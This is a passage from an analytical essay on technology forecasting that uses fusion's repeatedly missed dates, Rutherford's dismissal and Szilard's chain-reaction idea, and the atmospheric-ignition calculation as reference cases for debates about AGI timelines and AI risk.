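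Investors seem not to mind missed dates. *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy* (Proctor, 2026) reported that Helion was worth $15.5 billion after a funding round in June. *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026) reported that the company added $35 million in September, a week after Neuhauser's article. Neuhauser thinks Helion's bold claims helped it raise money in the first place. If so, companies have a reason to announce early dates and little reason to fear missing them.

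Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă*, a Romanian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, describes the state of fusion in September 2026. Fusion companies raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of the year, but no fusion experiment has produced more electricity than it used. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, said nobody would connect a fusion plant to the grid within five to ten years. Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

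### A different date for each budget

The most careful of the old forecasts was the US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which estimated when a demonstration reactor would be built under five levels of funding. Steady research at an arbitrary level might never produce one. Moderately growing budgets would lead to a reactor in the early 21st century, "aggressive" funding to one in 1998, and an accelerated programme to one in the early to mid-1990s. If the government granted every reasonable request at once, the date would be around 1990.

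The aggressive plan would have cost $15.5 billion in 1978 dollars, close to $80 billion today. The slower plan would have cost slightly more, $16.2 billion, because the laboratories would have had to pay their staff for longer.

Congress paid for none of the faster plans. In 1984, magnetic fusion received about $470 million, or roughly $300 million in 1978 money, less than half of the $648 million in the aggressive plan. By 1990 its budget was worth about half its 1978 level. The United States had by then spent a total of about $11 billion on fusion, in 1990 dollars, while the aggressive plan would have spent about $18 billion between 1978 and 1990 alone. In 1986 the Livermore laboratory finished a $372 million machine of the type Post favoured, and the government shut it down before anyone had run an experiment on it.

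The 1998 date was therefore a conditional projection, and because its condition failed, nobody can score it as simply wrong. ERDA had said that need, intent and funding were for "others" to decide. Congress came closest to following the first branch, in which a reactor might never come, and so far none has. Someone who told the public in 1976 that fusion would arrive by 2000 was making a different claim, which also depended on Congress continuing to pay for two decades. A person who gave the funding even odds, and gave engineers a 40% chance of meeting the date if they got it, should have put the chance of a reactor by 1998 at 20%.

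More money would probably have brought a reactor closer, but not by the plan's date of 1998. Congress did pay for the plan's first large machine, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton. ERDA expected it to start in mid-1981, but it started in December 1982. That was a delay of a year and a half on a five-year schedule, and three harder machines were still to follow. ITER has had tens of billions of dollars and is running almost two decades late, although some of that delay comes from dividing the work among seven partners.

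Post has less of an excuse. His timetable required budgets to rise, and for several years they rose steeply. The American programme cost about $30 million a year when he wrote, and by 1977 it had grown about tenfold, or almost sevenfold after inflation. For the first applications to come in the 1980s, engineers should have been designing power plants by then, but they were still building experiments to find out whether a tokamak could hold a hot enough plasma.

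### Better plasmas, later dates

While the dates slipped, the plasmas improved enormously. These triple products come from the compilation by Wurzel and Hsu, in units of keV·s/m³.

| Year | Machine | Triple product |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA | 0.0009 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1969 | T-3, Moscow | 0.02 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1976 | Princeton Large Torus | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, MIT | 120 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1995 | TFTR | 790 × 10¹⁸ |
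| 2023 | JET | 140 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2039 | ITER, planned | 7,400 × 10¹⁸ |

From T-3 to TFTR the figure multiplied by about 40,000 in 26 years, doubling every 20 months. At that pace tokamaks would have reached ITER's planned value around 2000. Instead, no tokamak has beaten TFTR in three decades. (JET's last campaigns were not trying to, and they did set records for the total energy released.)

The growth stopped largely because the next machine was too expensive. Heat takes longer to escape from a larger plasma, so the surest way to improve confinement is to build a bigger tokamak. Governments spent decades agreeing on one. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, hopes that stronger magnets will provide that confinement in a much smaller machine. It first aimed to run that machine, SPARC, in 2025, and Wurzel and Hsu now list it for 2027.

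Plasma physics had also been harder than it looked. The first magnetic bottles lost their plasma in microseconds because the whole plasma slid sideways across the field. By the early 1960s physicists had learned to shape the field to prevent this. Then they found that turbulence still carried the heat out in milliseconds, while a steady reactor needed to hold it for tenths of a second or more. Post believed in 1971 that this was "the last hurdle before scientific feasibility". In the early 1980s researchers discovered that tokamaks held heat less well the more strongly they were heated, and the researchers recovered only part of the loss.

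A fusion power plant needs more than a perfect plasma. ERDA's planners listed 21 things that a demonstration reactor needed, and only four were physics; the rest included materials, tritium, maintenance and economics. About 80% of the energy from fusing deuterium and tritium is carried by fast neutrons, which weaken the reactor's structure and make most metals radioactive. Tritium is very rare in nature, so a plant would have to breed its own from lithium, and nobody has done that at the rate required. Even if all of this works, the electricity may cost too much. Holdren points out that fuel is already a small part of the cost of fission power, and building the reactor is the expensive part.

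Researchers disagree about the main cause of the delays. In interviews with Gizmodo, Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory blames problems with materials, while Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded a fusion company, blames a lack of money. Both explanations are plausible, though each speaker could benefit from the remedy their explanation implies.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tried to find out whether the joke was true. They collected 45 published statements from 1986 to 2022 and concluded that fusion was 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 twenty years ago, 27.8 ten years ago and 17.8 now, which gives arrival dates of about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The expected date slipped by about 29 years over the first two decades and did not move in the third. That would be good news for fusion if the data were better, but about a dozen of the 45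 statements are versions of the joke itself, which the researchers counted as forecasts. One comes from a book that mentions the idea that fusion is always 50 years away in order to dispel it. Takeda also co-founded a fusion company.

Peter Turchi, who has worked in the field for sixty years, gives a gloomier version in *Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022). He writes that when research programmes were ten years old, the reactor was ten years away, and when they were thirty years old, it was thirty years away. This is Lindy's law again. Applied to 75 years of fusion research, it gives a 24% chance of success by 2050 (24 ÷ 99).

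Turchi adds that engineers used to make the same joke about electric rocket engines always being 30 years away. Hundreds of spacecraft now use them. He thinks it helped that engineers could quickly build and test one design after another, whereas a useful fusion experiment is so large and expensive that few people get a second try.

### Whether AI is the next fusion

Turchi's example weakens the joke as an argument against AI, because it shows that people also say "always decades away" about technologies that later arrive. People stop citing those technologies once they arrive, so the remaining examples always look hopeless.

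*AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post by Logan Zoellner on the forum LessWrong, makes a better argument. Zoellner expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, to take at least as long as fusion. As he describes it, scientists understand the physics of fusion, agree that a blueprint for it will work, and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. For AGI, nobody agrees on the underlying rules, most people think that existing designs will fail at any size, and the largest projects cost tens of millions.

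Zoellner's argument about money was weak and is now out of date. One reply objected that he had compared ITER, a decades-long construction project, with the cost of training a single AI model, when he should have counted all spending on AI hardware over a similar period. AI companies now spend far more in a year than ITER will cost in total. The reply also denied that scientists agree that tokamaks will provide useful energy. Zoellner answered that about 99% of people who have studied fusion believe a tokamak can reach a gain above 1. Both could be right, because a gain of 1 is far from enough for a working power plant. Zoellner's own forecast, which gave less than even odds of "positive energy" by 2035, is similarly vague. NIF achieved this in 2022 if he meant more energy than the laser delivered to the target, but nobody has yet produced net electricity from fusion.

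Zoellner is right that no theory of intelligence compares with the theory of plasma. This is a good reason to distrust confident dates for AGI, early or late. It's a weaker reason to expect a long wait, since engineers built good steam engines well before physicists could explain them. Fusion researchers have known the relevant laws for all seventy years, but that hasn't helped them predict when they would finish.

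Another commenter replied that experts keep underestimating how long fusion will take and overestimating how long AI will take. Zoellner disagreed, saying that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the 19th century. There are examples of both errors in AI forecasting. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would do any work a man could do within twenty years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that beating the top human players might take another ten years, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of them in 2016. Early forecasts about general AI look too optimistic, like those about fusion, while many recent ones about particular abilities were too pessimistic. Forecasters who underestimated progress in Go could still be overestimating progress toward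 AGI.

The usual evidence for the claim that AI is always decades away is a 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to*. They examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. They also found that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and that current predictions looked much like those that had already failed.

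In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, challenged the comparison of experts with non-experts. The published data had no column for expertise, and the analysis had apparently used a column recording how each person arrived at a date as a record of who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. The clustering of predictions at 15 to 25 years does not depend on that mistake, but it does depend on who publishes them, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in two centuries. The study is fair evidence that we learn little from someone's confident "twenty years", but it can't show that the true wait is longer.

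Risk proponents have a stronger reply, which is that an unfinished AI system can earn money and an unfinished fusion plant cannot. A fusion plant that returns 90% of the electricity it uses is worthless as a power station, so taxpayers or investors must fund every step before a working plant. An AI system that does part of a job can be worth paying for, and its sales help to fund the next system. Engineers can also release a new system within months, which gives AI the quick repetition that Turchi credits for electric rockets. This makes a stall like the one after TFTR less likely, though AI companies also rely on investors who expect the products to earn more than they do today.

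The triple product is a better skeptical argument than the joke. In 1995 a forecaster could have drawn a clean exponential through 26 years of data and expected a reactor-grade plasma by about 2000. Progress then stalled because the next step cost too much, and the triple product had never covered most of what a power plant needs. METR's measure of task length might have either weakness. Growth in such a measure helps predict dates only if funding continues and the measure covers most of what the final product requires. The second condition is easier to check for AI, because customers are already using the product.

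### Dates and danger

Based on the fusion record alone, a reader should expect AGI later than most announced dates, especially dates from companies that are raising money. How much later is less clear. Fission went from discovery to a working reactor in four years, and a reference class of "nuclear technologies" would have to include both fission and fusion.

Expecting powerful AI later would lower the estimated risk by less than skeptics might hope. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the concerned group put the risk at 20% and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Suppose the concerned group thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100, then lowered that to 60% because of fusion's missed dates. If nothing else changed, their risk estimate would fall to about 13%, still more than a hundred times the skeptical group's. A delay could also reduce the danger by giving people more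 time to prepare, but only if they used it.

Fusion cannot settle the rest of that disagreement, because the disputed dates were for a power station that hardly anyone feared. One commenter on Zoellner's post pointed out that only *controlled* fusion is hard. There is still no fusion power station, but the difficulty of building one did not delay the hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested at full scale in 1952. The commenter thought AGI would be more like the bomb, since it would need no delicate balance to keep running. The physics of fusion cannot show whether that is true of AI.

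## The nuclear chain reaction: Rutherford's dismissal and Szilard's forecast

Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, is the usual example of a technology that an expert dismissed and other people then built, whereas fusion is the usual example of one that experts promised and failed to deliver. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who expected power from atoms was "talking moonshine". Nine years later a reactor was running in Chicago. People who warn about AI risk tell this story to those who are sure that dangerous AI will never exist.

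### Thirty years of waiting

By 1903 physicists knew that atoms held enormous energy, because radium stays warmer than its surroundings without burning anything. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986) collected four decades of expert opinion on whether anyone could release that energy. The chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford in Montreal, wrote in 1903 that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", perhaps lacking only a detonator. Around 1915 he estimated that a pound of matter held as much energy as 150 tons of dynamite, and was convinced that people would learn to use it.

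Soddy was right about the energy but wrong about how people would release it. He hoped to speed up radioactive decay, and nobody has found a useful way to do that. He had even noticed the main obstacle, which was that a decaying radium atom does not set off its neighbours the way each part of an explosive does. His evidence showed that the energy existed but was little help in predicting whether anyone would ever release it.

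By the 1930s, the long wait had made hopes for atomic power look foolish. *Lord Rutherford Explores the Atom*, a newspaper article from 1936, recalled the old predictions that splitting the atom would either blow up the world or drive all its machinery. Rutherford had first split an atom in 1919 and had done it most days since, but the split atom still seemed "useless". A reader who judged atomic power by this record, as people now judge fusion, would have dismissed it less than three years before the discovery of fission.

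### What Rutherford said

Rutherford spoke at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on 11 September 1933, and accounts of his words differ. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes the next day's *Times*, in which he called bombarding atoms a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked for power there was talking moonshine. Badash and colleagues quote a milder version, in which he called it moonshine to say that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal". A biography of Rutherford gives the harshest version, in which he said people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, in *SPLITTING OF THE ATOM* (1933), ran the news under the words "A theory exploded" and reported that experiments had disproved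 the idea.

Rutherford was right about the methods of 1933, which are all that the mild version of his remark covers. The harsh version is a forecast about all future methods, and it was wrong, although "not likely ever" is weaker than "impossible".

Rutherford's physics was sound. The year before, his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. According to *Lord Rutherford's Work*, a newspaper report of the time, each split atom released a hundred times the energy of the particle that hit it, so one proton in a hundred would have had to split a nucleus to break even. The real share was closer to one in a billion, because the nucleus is tiny and its positive charge repels protons. The protons therefore carried about ten million times as much energy as the reactions released. Europhysics News (2011) points out that Rutherford's remark is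 true of single reactions, and that only a chain reaction changes the result.

The neutron, which another of his colleagues had discovered in 1932, has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it. Rutherford knew how useful that was. *Nature*'s report of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), describes the neutron as a "very powerful weapon of research" a few lines before it reports his "moonshine" remark. Rutherford lacked a reaction that would supply new neutrons as it used up the old ones.

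The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford knew better and was deliberately discouraging work that could lead to a terrible weapon. There is some support for this. In 1916 Rutherford said in public that he hoped nobody would release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. But he also told an old friend privately that if atomic disintegration were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet", and he had little reason to mislead a friend. Sincere doubt seems the simpler explanation. (It had happened, in fact. In 1972 French scientists discovered that a uranium deposit in Gabon had run as a natural reactor about two billion years ago.)

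### The missing element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalls realizing as he crossed Southampton Row that if an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. Popular accounts date the idea to 12 September, the day after the speech. Jardine, in *A Point of View*, notes that Szilard told the story in two ways and finds it more plausible that the idea came to him in early October, after weeks of thought.

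Szilard made a conditional projection that people could release atomic energy on a large scale if such an element existed. He did not know whether one did, but he was right that neutrons would carry the reaction, that each one had to produce more than one new neutron, and that there would be a minimum size.

Szilard's favourite candidate for a chain reaction was beryllium. According to published masses, its nucleus had enough energy to break apart and release a neutron, but the figure for helium was wrong and beryllium turned out to be stable. Szilard then wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements, but he could not interest other physicists. Patrick Blackett, a future Nobel laureate, told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though he might in Russia.

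Historians still argue about how much credit Szilard deserves. Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, calls the details of Szilard's 1934 patent "a confused mess". The patent relies on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed, and Wellerstein thinks a physicist at the time could reasonably have thought Szilard was a crank. Gene Dannen, who has studied Szilard for years, replied in the comments that the beryllium reaction would have worked according to the figures then available, and that Szilard had also correctly named uranium.

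Dannen has a point about beryllium, but uranium was closer to a lucky guess. Szilard suspected uranium because it emits alpha particles, but radium does too, and this has little to do with whether a neutron can split the nucleus. He never tested uranium, and Dannen thinks this was because he trusted the physicist Enrico Fermi, who had bombarded it with neutrons in 1934 and wrongly believed he was making heavier elements. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, and suggested withdrawing the patent. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were reporting that uranium hit by neutrons had produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split.

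### The multiplication factor

Splitting uranium releases energy because medium-sized nuclei hold together more tightly than very heavy ones. It also releases neutrons, about 2.4 on average for uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. Some of these escape from the material, and other atoms absorb some without splitting. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes:

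k = neutrons per fission × share of them that cause another fission

The average number of further fissions caused by each fission, k, corresponds to the reproduction number of an epidemic. With 2.4 neutrons per fission, k is exactly 1 when five neutrons in every twelve cause another fission. A larger lump of uranium has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of neutrons escapes and k is higher, which is why Szilard's chain reaction needed a minimum size.

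Start with 1,000 neutrons, and small differences in k soon have large effects.

| Multiplication factor | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 366 | fewer than 1 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 2,705 | about 21 million |

In a graphite reactor, a neutron lasts about a thousandth of a second before it causes another fission or is lost, so a thousand generations would take about one second. In a bomb, each fission can cause nearly two more on average, and the generations are roughly 100,000 times shorter. The physicist Edward Teller explained in an interview for Web of Stories that repeated doubling turns one neutron into a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty. About eighty steps would be enough to split a kilogram of uranium, and they would take less than a millionth of a second.

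Nobody could control a reactor by hand if every neutron came out at once. About 0.65% of them come out late, because some fragments of the split nuclei take from a fraction of a second to a minute or so to release a neutron. If k is 1.0006, the immediate neutrons alone give a factor of 1.0006 × 0.9935, or 0.994, which is below 1, so the reaction can grow only as fast as the *delayed neutrons* appear. A pile of uranium and graphite with this k doubles its output about every two minutes, instead of about once a second as it would without the delay.

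When k reaches about 1.0065, the immediate neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones, and the reaction abruptly speeds up. At 1.02, the reaction rate in the same pile would double almost twenty times a second.

### Ten per cent

News of fission reached Szilard in America in January 1939. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history, quotes his letter saying that the discovery "revives all the hopes and fears" he had felt in 1934 and 1935. Szilard thought physicists should keep their work on chain reactions secret from Germany, and asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to speak to Fermi, who had just moved to New York. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why, he said there was only a remote possibility that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and that by remote he meant 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that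 we may die of it".

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares retell this in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suspect that Fermi had no physical argument and that the idea just felt crazy to him. They conclude that even a great expert's first reaction is a poor guide to drastic change. They do not claim that every tiny chance of disaster deserves attention, since 10% is not tiny.

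Fermi's 10% estimate was too low. Heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than medium-sized ones, so a uranium nucleus that splits has neutrons to spare. But nobody had yet measured whether splitting released them, and one estimate that proves too low is weak evidence of bad judgement, as it was for the superforecasters in February 2020. Fermi also began experiments to find out, even though he considered the possibility nuts.

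Szilard ran his own test with Walter Zinn at Columbia University on 3 March 1939. They needed a source of slow neutrons, so that any fast neutrons they detected had to come from uranium fission. They produced the slow neutrons by exposing beryllium, Szilard's earlier, failed candidate for a chain reaction, to radium. They saw flashes that indicated fast neutrons, about two for each fission, and Szilard went home with little doubt that "the world was headed for grief".

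Yudkowsky and Soares are glad that Fermi lost the argument about secrecy. Secrecy failed at first, because a team in Paris published similar results in the spring of 1939. It was more effective in 1940, when Fermi reluctantly agreed to withhold his measurements showing that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons. German physicists, who had tested less pure graphite, turned to heavy water, which was much harder to get.

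### Margins and understanding

Fermi's reactor, Chicago Pile-1, stood under the stands of a university sports ground. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the same supplement, lists 330 tonnes of graphite and about 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide. The main control rod was a wooden plank with neutron-absorbing cadmium nailed to it. On 2 December 1942 Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and announced that this time the radioactivity would keep climbing. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a 16,000-fold increase, before he shut the pile down.

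Yudkowsky and Soares draw two lessons from this. The first is that the margins were narrow. The pile was useless at a k below 1 and worked at 1.0006, but another 0.65% would have made it run away, by which they mean a fire or a meltdown that poisoned part of Chicago. A graphite pile cannot explode like an atomic bomb. The second lesson is that Fermi stayed safe because he understood the process in advance, even though he had almost none of the inspections and rules that people now expect. They think nobody understands AI even a fraction as well.

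The pile is an example of a technology that can be harmless at one setting and disastrous at a slightly higher one, but it isn't evidence of how common such technologies are or whether AI is one of them. The margin is less frightening than it sounds, because operators can set k very precisely by moving control rods. More than 400 power reactors now run inside that margin, and most operators have never had a serious accident.

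The second lesson is stronger, and Fermi's method of finding the threshold supports it further. A pile with k below 1 multiplies the neutrons from a small source by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. As workers added layers, Fermi's team plotted the inverse of this number, which falls towards zero as k approaches 1. From the graph, they could predict roughly which layer would bring the pile to its threshold, well before they laid it. Smaller piles gave a clear warning, but only to people who knew from theory what to plot. AI developers also test smaller models before building larger ones, but they have no agreed quantity that reaches zero at the point of danger.

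Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nuclear scientists' understanding had limits. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb released about three times the energy its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. At Hanford in Washington state, the first large reactor started up in September 1944 and shut itself down within a day or so, because fission was producing a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons extremely well. The physicists had not foreseen this. DuPont's engineers, who did not entirely trust the physicists' calculations, had built several hundred more fuel channels than the design called for as a safety margin, and filling them overcame the xenon.

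### When an expert says no

Tom Chivers, a science writer, draws a more modest conclusion from the case in UnHerd. He imagines an educated person in the early 1930s who hears Soddy say that atoms can power or destroy cities and Rutherford say that this is nonsense. This person can't judge the physics and so should be uncertain. Chivers argues that anyone uncertain whether a new technology could destroy the world should be "a bit scared". He sees the same situation in AI today. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three men often called its godfathers, warn of human extinction, while the third, Yann LeCun, calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous".

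This is good advice for someone with no other information. But expert disagreement does not make the two sides equally likely to be right. Chivers also gives no probability, so his reader cannot tell whether to stockpile food or just read the news more closely. The reader could also ask what an expert's argument covers. Rutherford's argument applied to firing protons at a target, but his listeners took it to cover every method. Similarly, an argument that today's language models cannot reach human-level intelligence does not show that other designs cannot.

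In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, criticizes a report by prominent AI researchers for calling superhuman robots probably impossible. He found no argument or evidence for the claim in the report. He has also used Rutherford and Szilard to suggest that a declaration of impossibility can be out of date within hours. That example depends on the version of the story in which Szilard had his idea on 12 September, and even in that version the idea was missing a part. It took five years to find the missing part and four more to build a reactor.

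The later interval, from 1938 to 1945, is the worrying one for people who have to prepare. In December 1938 Szilard, who knew as much about chain reactions as anyone, was ready to give up his patent on them. Less than seven years later, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### The report that missed it

Don Howard, a philosopher at Notre Dame, writes in *Apocalyptomania* (2017) that a report commissioned by President Roosevelt in 1937 failed to anticipate nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics, jet aircraft and computers. Time's *Whither Technology?* gives the report's length as 450,000 words. Howard argues that if so many experts writing at such length could miss so much, we should put little trust in forecasts about AI.

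Nuclear energy is a weak item on Howard's list. He says that the scientific basis for "nearly all" of these inventions existed in 1937, but fission was not discovered until more than a year later. In April 1937, *May Yet Tap Atom's Energy, Yale Scientist Declares* (Science News) did report one scientist's hopes for nuclear energy, but an official panel that predicted reactors then would have been guessing.

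Howard's larger problem is that his examples are all of experts who expected too little change. They give us reason to distrust anyone who says what technology will be like in thirty years, including someone who says that it will stay manageable. To support his argument, he needs examples of failed alarms, such as Ehrlich's predicted famines. In the same essay, he also predicted that companies would keep building AI for single tasks because there was no demand for anything else. Within a few years, their best-known products were general-purpose systems that write, program and answer questions on almost any subject.

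### The proposals that failed

We remember the story of Szilard thinking of the nuclear chain reaction at a traffic light because uranium turned out to sustain one. Other serious scientists have had ideas for releasing nuclear energy that seemed about as promising but failed.

In 1956 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues at Berkeley saw muons, short-lived particles like heavy electrons, cause hydrogen nuclei to fuse without high temperatures. A muon can go on to cause more fusions, and the group briefly thought they had solved the world's fuel problems. But the muon sometimes sticks to the helium produced. In the best experiments, a muon causes about 150 fusions before it is lost, and together these release roughly half the energy needed to make a muon.

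In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons said they had achieved fusion at room temperature in a jar of heavy water, but other laboratories could not reproduce it. Ten years later a group in Texas reported that X-rays from a dental machine could make a form of hafnium release its stored nuclear energy early. The Pentagon funded research into this effect, which was close to what Soddy had hoped for, but more sensitive experiments elsewhere did not find it.

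Nobody seems to have counted how many such proposals succeed, and it would be hard to do because most leave little record. Medicine has better records because regulators track human trials. Drugs enter these trials with a known molecule and promising results in animals, and about one in ten reaches the market. In 1933 nobody knew of an element that could sustain Szilard's chain reaction, so a physicist could reasonably have given his idea less than a 10% chance of working.

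The case therefore refutes the argument that something is impossible because a great expert says so. It doesn't show that experts are usually wrong to dismiss bold ideas, because popular books are about the few that worked. Chivers's advice to be uncertain would have applied equally to atomic power in 1933 and cold fusion in the spring of 1989, so it could not have told anyone which was real. Researchers needed measurements to settle such questions. They found that each fission released about two neutrons, enough to sustain a chain reaction, and that each muon catalyzed 150 fusions, too few to produce net energy.

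## Nuclear catastrophe: forecasts of ignition, spread and war

Once physicists expected an atomic bomb to work, some of its designers worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. By the early 1960s, prominent people were warning that as many as 25 countries would soon have bombs, and that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. None of this happened, but ignition was the only one of these dangers that anyone could rule out with a calculation.

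### Setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested to a group of physicists at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to fuse the nitrogen nuclei in air. The energy released would heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too, and the fire would spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's later view that it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. Hans Bethe, who ran the theory division at Los Alamos, recalled that several physicists did the calculation and found ignition "incredibly impossible".

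The fullest surviving version of the argument is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared two rates. Hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse. It loses energy because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air around it. The fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses, so they calculated

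safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

and checked whether it fell below 1 at any temperature.

Where they didn't know something, they assumed the worst. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that any two that touched would fuse, and that each fusion released as much energy as the most powerful of the likely reactions. Even with these assumptions, the safety factor never dropped below about 1.6. Experiments in the 1970s indicated that nitrogen fuses less than half as readily as they had assumed, so the true minimum is probably above 3.

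Air would come within a factor of 1.6 of burning only at more than 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the centre of an atomic explosion. The hot region would also need a radius of about 57 metres, because the fast particles from each fusion would escape a smaller region before heating it. At that temperature, the nuclei in such a sphere would hold as much energy as 18,000 megatons of TNT, or 360 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. In a region that large, electrons would also lose energy to the light they collided with, which would widen the margin.

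Konopinski, Marvin and Teller conceded a distant chance that air could burn in some more complicated way. They wrote that even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore laboratory, showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. The oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium as they have, and igniting them would then take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

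### Compton's three in a million

Most people who cite this episode remember the figure of three in a million, which comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about that, and that calculations had put the chance slightly lower.

No such calculation seems to exist. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in LA-602 that could be used to derive a probability. He asked Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected Buck's article, so Kent infers that he did give the figure and regarded three in a million as roughly the limit of acceptable risk. In a world of 2.3 billion people,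 a risk of that size is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting anyone born later.

Bethe objected to giving any probability. When a radiation physicist, Horace Dudley, revived the fear in 1975, Bethe replied: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right about the physics. Someone deciding in 1945 whether to go ahead, though, also had to allow for a mistake in the argument:

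risk = P(sound) × risk if sound + P(flawed) × risk if flawed

Suppose the risk is zero if the argument is sound, the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of ignition given such a flaw is one in a hundred. These invented numbers give a total risk of one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit.

Bomb designers did make serious mistakes. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), an essay on the risks of superintelligent AI, begins with Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb whose designers misjudged how its lithium would behave. The ignition argument was better protected against that kind of error because Konopinski and his colleagues used the highest reaction rate they could justify instead of the one they thought likely.

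### What a reassurance covers

Physicists had also reassured the public in 1940, but less accurately. *Don't Worry*, by Anders Sandberg, discusses a *Scientific American* article from that year that told readers uranium could not blow up New York. A French team had placed a large mass of uranium under water, and the chain reaction had died out. The team cautioned that this might hold only for their experiment, but the article reported that most scientists thought it "very likely true in general". Two and a half years later, Fermi's pile kept a chain reaction going by slowing the neutrons with graphite.

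Sandberg argues that evidence of safety under known conditions carries over to new ones only if nobody can change the conditions, the result extends smoothly, or whatever has been ruled out is needed for the harm. The French experiment met none of these tests. LA-602 met them much better because it covered every temperature and nobody can change what the air is made of. Sandberg thinks claims that AI is too unreliable to improve itself or do much damage repeat the error of 1940, because engineers may find a way to make it reliable. That is a fair criticism of extrapolating from the failures of today's models, but it doesn't show that such a method, AI's equivalent of graphite, exists.

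Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns on AI safety, wants AI companies to calculate the danger of what they are building, as the bomb's designers did. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he made a similar calculation and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He and three students call the chance of losing control of such a system the "Compton constant". PC Gamer quotes him as saying that it's not enough for a company to say "we feel good about it".

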